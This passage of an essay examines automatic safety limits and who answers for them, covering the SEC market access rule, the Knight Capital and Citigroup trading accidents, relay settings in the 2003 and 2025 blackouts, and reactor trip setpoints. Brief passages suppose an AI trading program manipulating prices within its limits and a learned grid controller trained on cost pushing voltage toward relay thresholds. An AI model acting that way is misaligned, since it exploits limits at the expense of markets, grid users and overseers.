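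At the time, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's own identifier, the code an exchange uses to identify which member an order comes from. In the most extreme version, called naked access, the customer's computers sent orders straight to the exchange without any filter. The broker was legally responsible for all this trading, but might not know it was happening and had no way to stop it.

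The rule ended naked access by requiring automatic checks before an order enters the market. These checks take time, and trading firms compete over millionths of a second. One commenter on the draft rule warned that the delay could destroy the business model of some trading arrangements. But because the rule covers every broker with market access, no firm can gain an advantage by removing its checks.

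### What a broker must block

The broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop:

- orders that would take a customer past its credit limit, or the broker past the limit on its own capital
- orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that seem to duplicate earlier ones
- orders for securities that the customer or the broker may not trade
- orders that break a rule which the broker can only obey beforehand, such as a ban on trading a stock during a halt

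The broker must also keep unauthorized people off its trading systems, and its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

Some firms wanted to count only completed trades toward the credit and capital limits, since many trading strategies place far more orders than they expect to fill. The SEC refused because a fast program could far exceed the limits before its completed trades were counted. Brokers have to count orders as they enter them. They may discount orders that are unlikely to be filled, as long as they keep checking the model they use to estimate that likelihood.

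The credit limit covers a customer's total exposure, so splitting a large purchase into small orders doesn't evade it. But a customer may trade on several exchanges at once, and the check at one may not have data on orders at the others. The release gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges. The broker can set a $200,000 limit at each, but it can't raise one limit because the customer hasn't used another. This leaves some of the customer's credit unused, but it keeps the total within $1 million even if the five checks share no information.

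The rule contains no dollar figures. Brokers set the limits, and the SEC regulates how they do it. A broker has to look into each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, choose a limit, document the decision and keep the limit up to date. Leaving the choice to brokers is sensible because a limit that suits a pension fund could be useless for a high-speed trader, but it also means that a badly chosen limit can stay in place until someone challenges it.

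### Direct and exclusive control

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its controls on orders. Only its own staff can decide to change a setting, and they must be able to monitor the controls in real time. The broker can buy the software from another company and run it on that company's premises, but the company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. A customer may add stricter limits of its own but can't supply the broker's controls, however good its technology is, because the SEC did not want customers to police themselves.

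The one exception is for customers that are themselves registered brokers. Such a customer often knows more about the investor behind an order, so the first broker can delegate some of the regulatory checks to it by written contract. The first broker can't delegate the credit and capital limits, and it remains responsible for the checks it does delegate. This gives exchanges a single party to pursue. The New York Stock Exchange had told the SEC that it would be impractical to work out who was behind each order before deciding whom to hold responsible.

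When a customer's program trades through a broker, the broker sets the limit and the program's owner can't change it, which closely matches the idea of an enforced boundary. The separation is weaker when the broker's own software causes the trouble, as in the accidents at Knight and Citigroup, because the same firm runs the program and sets its limits.

Each year, the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification. Some commenters asked the SEC to let a compliance officer or an outside firm sign instead. The SEC required the chief executive, or an equivalent officer, to sign because it wanted the most senior manager to take responsibility.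 The broker keeps the certificate in its records, where regulators can inspect it.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the accident to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once the parent order was filled.

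In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

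After the market opened, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

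Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the open, and technicians tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Forty-five minutes was too short for staff to diagnose the problem. They could have disconnected the router from the market without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that.

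Knight already had limits that might have helped, but they had gaps. It restricted how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market, but didn't apply this restriction to orders that, like these, arrived before the open for the opening auction. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where many of the unwanted shares were accumulating, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The screen that managers used to monitor positions didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

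Knight lacked a firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders, although the market access rule required one. It also had no check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A firm-wide limit wouldn't have prevented the first mistaken trades, but it would have stopped later ones without anyone having to understand Power Peg.

Knight had assessed its controls when the rule came into force. Its staff listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

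Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, certifying that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed, but treated it as a violation by the firm. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Signing off on a firm's controls can also become a formality, even when the signers have time to read carefully.

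Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to its announcement of the settlement (2013). The firm was the only respondent, so neither the technician nor the chief executive faced a penalty in that case. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The risk of losing hundreds of millions of dollars had not led Knight to build the missing limit, which suggests that the threat of a larger fine might not have worked either.

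### Citigroup, 2022

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's accident. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the mistaken order through Citigroup's systems, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier warnings.

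On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, which would have revealed the mistake. But the price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

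A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One warning near the bottom was for a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, but because of the missing price data it didn't give the basket's value. A final confirmation box showed that the remaining orders came to about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

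The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket (the values are rounded).

| Outcome | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Whole basket | 349 | $444 billion |

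The soft limits generated 646 warnings but didn't block any of the basket. The hard limits blocked more than half of its value, even though the trader hadn't read the warnings.

The rest got through because the hard limits applied to each stock separately. One cancelled any order above $2 billion, and another any order above 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have been worth almost $700 billion without breaching the first limit. An AI agent with a cap on each payment but none on its total spending has the same weakness.

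Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire London basket. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the accident, nine years after the New York desk got its limit. It also cut the hard limit on individual stock orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

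Four billion dollars is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A hard limit has to be high enough to allow the largest legitimate trade, so many smaller mistakes will fall below it. Soft limits can catch those mistakes, but only if traders pay attention to the warnings. Citigroup's traders often had little reason to pay attention. In an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up and explained that traders saw it frequently. In August of that year, internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring how traders used overrides in this order system. Showing a few serious warnings separately, or requiring a second person to approve overrides, would have made the soft limits more effective.

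Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader realized the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders, about 14 minutes after they entered the trading system. That was 24 times the intended amount, but only about 0.3% of the basket. Automatic controls had already suspended most of the orders. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Its purpose was to get a good price, but it also slowed the sales and gave the trader time to intervene. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares. Citigroup lost $48 million.

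The staff responsible for monitoring the orders didn't stop them. The team that normally monitored the desk was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That risk team emailed the covering team twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

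### Limits that moved or stopped working

Citigroup had not properly tracked changes to some of its limits. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15%. The change had a good reason, but nobody reviewed it afterwards, and the threshold was still 15% more than two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the accident.

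Traders could also change some of the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients, according to the PRA. They didn't know they needed approval from an internal risk council, and didn't get it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most of them probably did little harm. But a limit isn't enforced if traders can raise it whenever they like, even if company policy forbids it.

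In May 2021, another control stopped working. Citigroup had switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug disabled several others at the same time, including the one that blocked duplicate orders. The system then sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup, whose staff monitoring the algorithm had relied on the disabled control to alert them.

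After the 2022 accident, an outside reviewer found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not tested how an order would pass through all of them. Testing the whole route could have exposed gaps between the controls. Such testing tends to be neglected when people are responsible for individual systems but nobody is responsible for the whole route.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after each gave a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. By mid-2022, Citigroup had fixed most of the problems identified in its internal reviews, and it planned to deal with the rest by the end of 2025.

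### Trading halts

A trading halt applies to everyone in the market, whatever limits their brokers have set. US exchanges set the thresholds for market-wide halts in rules that the SEC approves. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The two shorter halts don't apply near the end of the day. Other rules briefly pause trading in an individual stock when its price moves too sharply.

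Brokers are accountable for the limits on their own orders, while exchanges and the SEC are accountable for trading halts. When an exchange halts a stock, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers' automatic checks to block new orders that would violate the halt.

Market-wide halts would not have made up for the limits that Knight and Citigroup lacked. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out. The 4% fall in European shares in 2022 would not have reached even the lowest US threshold. A broker's limit can block a mistaken order before it affects prices, whereas a halt starts only after prices have moved. But a halt can help when no firm is at fault or nobody knows which one is. It gives people fifteen minutes to find out what is happening and cancel orders they no longer want.

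### Trades or controls, firms or people

Regulators penalized both firms mainly for inadequate controls. The SEC found that Knight had been violating the market access rule since July 2011, more than a year before the accident. It also faulted the orders themselves, because Knight had mislabeled short sales (sales of shares the seller doesn't own) and hadn't arranged to borrow the shares. Contract law determines whether a mistaken automatic trade is binding, a question Singapore's courts considered in Quoine v B2C2.

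The FCA also based its calculation of Citigroup's fine on the missing control. It started with the £480.8 million of revenue that desks using the order system had earned since May 2013, when New York got its hard limit on baskets. It took 15% of this for the seriousness of the breach, reduced the result by 45%, mainly for mitigating factors, and then applied the settlement discount. It chose 15% partly because of the fall in European markets, but it did not use the basket's $444 billion value in the calculation.

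Both fines followed an accident. The PRA had criticized Citigroup's controls repeatedly since 2018, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of hard and soft limits on large trades. Citigroup had to explain itself during those years, but it didn't pay a fine until after the market had fallen. A firm with equally poor controls that avoided an accident might never have to account for them in public.

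Regulators penalised the firms in both cases. This seems fair to Citigroup's trader, whose typing error the PRA called the immediate cause, because people will inevitably make such mistakes sometimes and the firm's controls should have stopped this one. It is a less satisfactory way to hold accountable whoever was responsible for the controls. The FCA reported that Citigroup never extended New York's basket limit to the London system. Someone must have had the job of deciding whether to extend it, and a fine on the firm doesn't require that person to explain the decision.

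The rules do identify some of the people involved, which makes it easier to find the right person to question. In the US, the chief executive signs the certificate, and FINRA's guidance refers to a rule that people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register. In Britain, according to the FCA's summary of the requirements, a firm needs a designated senior manager's authority to introduce or substantially change an algorithmic system. At Knight, however, the defective certificate led to a finding against the firm rather than the person who signed it.

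If an AI model sent orders through a US broker, the broker would have to apply the same credit, price and size limits as for any other program, and would be responsible for those limits even if nobody could explain the model's choices. A program might still manipulate a stock's price with orders that are each unremarkable and within the customer's credit limit. The SEC's rule leaves fraud and manipulation largely to surveillance after the trade, when people have to work out what a series of orders was meant to achieve.

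## Protective relays on power grids

Protective relays disconnect lines, transformers and generators when a measurement crosses a setting that an engineer chose in advance. They prevent a lot of damage, but in August 2003 and April 2025 they helped turn local problems into blackouts that each affected about 50 million people. Some of these relays had settings that broke the rules, but others worked as their owners intended.

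A broker's limits mostly affect its own orders, but relays owned by many different companies act on the same grid. When one relay disconnects equipment, the voltages and currents at the others change.

### What a relay measures

The simplest relays compare one measurement with one setting. An overcurrent relay operates when the current is too high, and an overvoltage relay when the voltage is too high, sometimes after a short delay to let a brief spike pass.

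Long transmission lines usually have distance relays, which divide the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance, measured in ohms. This impedance falls sharply during a short circuit because the voltage drops while the current rises. It also shows roughly where the fault is, since every kilometer of line adds impedance. On a line with 0.4 ohms per kilometer, a reading of 20 ohms indicates a fault about 50 kilometers away.

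Engineers typically give a distance relay several zones. The first covers most of the relay's own line, and the relay operates at once for a fault there. The second zone extends a little past the end of the line and has a delay of a fraction of a second. A third zone may extend well into neighboring lines, with a delay of a second or more, so that the relay can act as a backup if the equipment closer to a fault fails. The further a zone reaches, the higher the impedance at which the relay operates, and the harder it is to tell a distant fault from a heavy load.

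Older relays are electromechanical, and newer ones run fixed formulas, not AI, on a small processor. With the same settings and measurements, a relay should do the same thing every time, so investigators who have both can usually work out why it operated.

An operator cannot approve a disconnection before a protective relay triggers it, because a short circuit can damage equipment and destabilize generators within a fraction of a second. Even the delay on a distance relay's third zone, which provides backup protection, is too short for someone in a control room to find out what has happened.

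### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and disconnected between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran them, had failed about an hour earlier, so its operators didn't realize how bad things were getting. The power those lines had carried moved to other lines and overloaded them.

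One of these, the line from Sammis to Star, was carrying more current than its emergency rating allowed, and the voltage in the area was low. Low voltage divided by high current gives a low apparent impedance, which the relay could not distinguish from that of a distant short circuit. Just before 4:06 the relay, working as designed, disconnected the line, although there was no fault on it.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) calls the loss of the Sammis-Star line, at 16:05:57, a "seminal event" after which failures began to spread beyond northeastern Ohio. Power surged along other routes around Lake Erie, relays disconnected more lines and generators, and within about seven minutes the cascade was largely over. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand across eight US states and Ontario, according to the task force's *Interim Report* (2003).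 Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

A relay with a shorter reach would not have cleared the trees, repaired the alarms or reduced the load. But an overloaded line heats up over minutes, which operators can use to reduce the flow, and the relay removed whatever time they had left. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. A person could have supervised this problem, at least in principle, but the relay intervened because its setting covered a situation that didn't need an instant response.

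### PRC-023 and a worked setting

The rule that followed, version 2 of the NERC standard PRC-023, *Transmission Relay Loadability*, requires that relay settings not limit how much load a line can carry or interfere with operators' ability to take remedial action. Relays must still detect all faults reliably. In other words, relays should deal with short circuits and leave overloads to operators for as long as the line can withstand them.

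The standard gives owners several ways to comply. Under the main one, a relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's four-hour rating (the current it can carry for about four hours) in the season when that rating is highest. If that rating is 1,000 amperes, the relay must not disconnect the line at 1,500 amperes or less. Owners have to check this at 85% of normal voltage, because low voltage made the load in Ohio look like a fault.

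For a distance relay, the engineer has to convert the current into ohms. On a 345-kilovolt line, the normal voltage between one conductor and the ground is about 199,000 volts, and 85% of that is about 169,000. The lowest impedance that the relay must tolerate as load is therefore:

169,000 volts ÷ 1,500 amperes ≈ 113 ohms

Suppose an engineer has given the relay a reach of 120 ohms in the direction of the load. On an ordinary day, with 1,000 amperes and full voltage, the apparent impedance is about 199 ohms and nothing happens. At 1,500 amperes and 85% voltage it falls to 113 ohms, which is within the relay's reach, so the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. The engineer must shorten the reach to less than 113 ohms. (The full calculation also includes the phase angle between voltage and current, which the standard sets at 30 degrees for this test. Faults usually have a larger angle,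 so a relay can have a longer reach toward faults than toward load.)

The standard sets only a minimum, and the company that owns the relay chooses the actual value, whereas a nuclear regulator approves the settings of a reactor's shutdown system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), the order approving the first version, lists transmission owners, generator owners and distribution providers as the companies that must comply.

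NERC and its regional organizations audit these companies and can penalize violations, subject to FERC's review. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, before adjustment for inflation. NERC's reliability rules were voluntary in 2003. Congress authorized their enforcement in 2005, as the task force had recommended, but FERC didn't approve PRC-023 until March 2010, more than six years after the blackout.

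An owner can violate PRC-023 without causing a blackout. An auditor can compare a relay's setting with the line's rating, find that the relay would operate at 1,400 amperes, and require a correction before anything fails. This is an advantage over waiting for an accident, as regulators did at Knight Capital and Citigroup, but each check covers only one relay and one line.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

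The blackout in Spain and Portugal started with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Specialists from Austria and Hungary, whose grids had not been affected, led the panel. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E's summary of the investigation, describes the blackout as the first of its kind. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on causes in March 2026.

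Voltage on a transmission grid depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. If equipment that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises.

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this also left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report. The timings below come from that account and from the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel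 Final Report* (2026), except for the last, which is from Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises at many points as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | An overvoltage relay disconnects a transformer near Granada, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
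| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plants disconnected. The three large losses totaled 2,010 megawatts. Smaller plants and rooftop solar panels also disconnected, often without the grid operator being able to observe it. The blackout was complete 32 seconds after the Granada disconnection.

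Spain and Portugal both had automatic plans to save the grid by disconnecting customers. The plans worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers helps with a shortage but does little for excessive voltage, and can make it worse by lightening the load on the lines. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

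### Settings that broke the rules and settings that didn't

At least ten disconnections violated requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some generators had overvoltage relays set below the voltage they were required to withstand. Some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a short spike pass, and some measured the voltage away from their connection to the grid, where it could differ.

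Other equipment contributed even though it followed the rules. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. An older plant could therefore disconnect just above 435 kilovolts and still comply, even though the grid was allowed to run up to that level. The ENTSO-E panel found that many protection settings diverged from requirements "or were not aligned with system needs".

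Many renewable plants also ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in proportion to useful output. Suppose a solar plant delivers 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it will absorb only 10 units, even if the voltage is too high and the grid needs it to absorb more. The Spanish rules at the time called for this.

Conventional plants were supposed to match their reactive power to a reference value at least 75% of the time. Several large ones did not, though the panel noted that some may have had exemptions. The rules set no required response time, and missing the target had no financial consequence.

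Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators connected and disconnected them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The voltage then rose too fast for operators to decide to connect the rest and carry out the switching. The panel recommended automating the reactors.

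The investigators could not explain every disconnection. According to Modern Power Systems' article on the factual report, the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies, and some data was still missing when it published the report. The research institute EPRI notes that many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties, and that overvoltage relays disconnected these substations during the cascade. A solar farm owner with good settings may therefore have lost its connection because of another company's relay.

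Even on the scale that European grid operators use to classify incidents, the high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation. Voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, and the scale covers only episodes longer than 30 seconds, according to a passage of the final report that gruizlegal (2026) reproduces. The blackout itself received the highest classification, but a similar 16-second episode that ended safely might not have been classified as a voltage problem.

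### Who blamed whom

The Spanish government, the grid operator and the generating companies disagreed almost immediately about who was responsible. In June 2025 the government published its own report, which WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout* made available to readers outside Spain. The government blamed Red Eléctrica, the transmission grid operator, for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage that day. It also blamed conventional plants for absorbing less reactive power than they should have, and said some plants had disconnected improperly. Red Eléctrica answered that its planning had been sound and that the blackout would not have happened if conventional plants had met their obligations. The large generating companies said controlling voltage was the operator's job and it had not scheduled enough plants to do it.

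These claims can all be partly true. A plan can be adequate if every plant does what it should, yet leave too little margin for plants that don't. The European panel did not decide between the claims, because its mandate was technical and it expressly left liability to national authorities. pv magazine reported that the panel's findings covered the operator, generators and regulation.

On 17 April 2026, Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, which can impose penalties, opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a possible "very serious" breach related to how it scheduled generation on the day of the 2025 blackout. Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica* (2026) reports that the CNMC also opened 19 cases for possible "serious" breaches at gas, renewable and nuclear plants owned by companies including Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and Repsol. El Món's *Nou expedient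 sancionador a Iberdrola per l'apagada general del 2025* describes 35 further cases, including a very serious one against the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants, followed by another very serious case against Iberdrola, which brought the total to 56.

The CNMC said that none of the first 20 cases implied that a company had caused the blackout. It was pursuing breaches of duty, some of which it believed had lasted a long time. This makes the cases easier to prove, since the regulator doesn't need to show that the grid would have survived if one plant had behaved differently. But Spain could end up with dozens of penalties and no finding that anyone was responsible for the blackout.

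No penalty was final by early December 2026. The CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). On 3 December, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated the first proposed fines, all for minor breaches, and was preparing to send them to the companies. Spanish law caps fines at €600,000 for a minor breach, €6 million for a serious one and €60 million for a very serious one.

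In October the CNMC had also criticized how Red Eléctrica coordinated the restoration of power. It wanted the operator to exercise more control over the plants that restart the grid and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process, as González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

According to El Món, Red Eléctrica put the cost of the operations that followed the blackout at €666 million, or about four cents a day for each consumer. Even if the CNMC imposed the maximum fine of €600,000 in each of fifty minor cases, the fines would total €30 million.

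### When every setting is acceptable

Suppose ten plants are each helping to hold down the voltage, and their relays disconnect them at 436, 437, 438 kilovolts and so on up to 445. The rules require plants to stay connected up to 435, so all ten settings comply. When the voltage reaches 436, the first plant disconnects.

If losing one plant raises the voltage by half a kilovolt, the voltage settles at 436.5 kilovolts, below the second plant's setting, and no other plant disconnects. If the rise is 1.5 kilovolts, the voltage reaches 437.5 and the second plant disconnects. The third disconnects at 439, and eventually all ten do.

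The two cases have the same settings but differ in how strongly each disconnection affects the others, which depends on the whole grid and changes during the day. An auditor could inspect all ten plants, find nothing wrong and still not know which outcome to expect. The plants' owners could truthfully say they had followed the rules.

Grid operators test the system as a whole, but mostly against the loss of one large component at a time. Digital Substation says that all the operators' coordination calculations showed the grid passing this test on the morning of the blackout. The test is less useful when failures are not independent, as when a rise in voltage can disconnect many plants at once.

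Somebody therefore has to answer for how the settings fit together, as well as for each setting. A plant's owner is poorly placed to do this because it can't see the other plants. The grid operator can see most of the grid, but it can be accountable for the combination only if it knows the settings and can have them changed. In Spain it often lacked this information, particularly for small solar installations. The regulator, the CNMC, is responsible for the narrow gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants may disconnect, because no plant or operator could widen it alone. The CNMC had confirmed to the panel that voltages up to 435 kilovolts could sometimes occur. It is now judging companies that worked under those rules, but its cases are not a review of the rules.

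The panel's recommendations would divide the work among these bodies. Spain would keep to the European limit of 420 kilovolts, at least 15 kilovolts below the level at which plants may disconnect. Grid operators would verify generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on a day when nothing else goes wrong. Investigating on quiet days seems especially valuable, since a plant that disconnects too early then reveals a bad setting while doing little harm. National regulators would check whether rules are working and penalize companies that ignore them. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

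Parts of this blackout were not so hard to foresee, even though ENTSO-E calls it unprecedented. The missing margin was visible in the rules, and Power Magazine reports that the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe. It would be unfair to blame someone for an interaction that no competent engineer could have foreseen. But a body responsible for the combination could reasonably be required to explain why it accepted the missing margin, even if nobody could have predicted the order in which the plants would disconnect.

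In the United States, another NERC standard, PRC-027, requires owners to coordinate their relays to operate in the right order during a fault. This covers one kind of interaction, but it would not have kept the data centers on the grid in July 2024, because their own controls disconnected them.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller is software whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from a rule an engineer wrote. The investigators of the 2025 blackout did not attribute any of it to such software. They described relays, plants with fixed control modes, and people switching reactors by hand. Their remedies are also conventional, and ENTSO-E says the technology for them already exists. Automating a shunt reactor can be as simple as connecting it when the voltage passes a set value.

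There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 about learned controllers elsewhere on the grid, and an investigation of one blackout can't show that no company uses them. Grid companies use machine learning to forecast demand and wind and solar output, but an operator or a conventional program still decides what to switch. Official guidance on AI in industrial control systems also favors keeping people responsible for safety decisions.

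If a grid company let a learned controller manage voltage, relays could still disconnect equipment whenever the controller made a bad choice, which would protect the equipment but not necessarily the grid. A controller trained to reduce costs might learn to run the voltage close to the relays' settings, where one disconnection could start a cascade. The company would need a separate limit on how close the controller could go, and whoever set that limit would need to know the settings of relays that the company doesn't own.

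## Automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors

Equipment at a nuclear plant shuts down the reactor when a measurement crosses a preset limit, without waiting for an operator. American grid companies choose their own relay settings within a standard, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, must approve a nuclear plant's limits before the plant runs, and they become part of its license.

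Few boundaries are supported by as much law, analysis and inspection as those for automatic reactor shutdown. Even so, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The automatic shutdown had worked, but operators then reduced the flow from a cooling system that had also started automatically.

### How a reactor trips

Engineers call a sudden automatic shutdown a trip. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, sensors measure quantities such as pressure, coolant flow and the number of neutrons, which indicates how much power the reactor is producing. Several separate sensors measure each quantity, and each sensor feeds a device that compares its reading with a fixed limit. If enough readings cross the limit, often two out of three, breakers open and cut the electricity to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in,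 absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure at the magnets also releases the rods and shuts down the reactor.

Requiring two of three sensors to detect a problem before the reactor shuts down protects against both missed problems and false alarms. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real problem and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Under the two-out-of-three rule, both rates fall to about 0.03%, provided the sensors fail independently. This protection would fail if a technician made the same calibration mistake on all three.

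### Why the setting is below the limit

*Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Reagan, Tuley and colleagues, 2000) gives the trip settings for Unit 2 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. At full power, the reactor trips if neutron readings reach 109% of rated power. It also trips if the pressure reaches 2,375 pounds per square inch (psi), although the plant's safety analysis assumes this trip starts at 2,405 psi.

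The trip setting of 2,375 psi is 30 psi below the pressure at which the safety analysis assumes the reactor will trip, to allow for instrument error. If a sensor reads 20 psi too low, the reactor will trip at a real pressure of 2,395 psi, which is still in time. If the plant had put the setting at 2,405 psi, the same sensor would let the pressure reach 2,425 psi before the trip, which is higher than the safety analysis assumes.

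To work out how large the gap must be, engineers combine the possible errors from the sensor, its calibration, the temperature around it and so on. Independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction, so the engineers don't simply add them up. For three independent errors a, b and c, they use:
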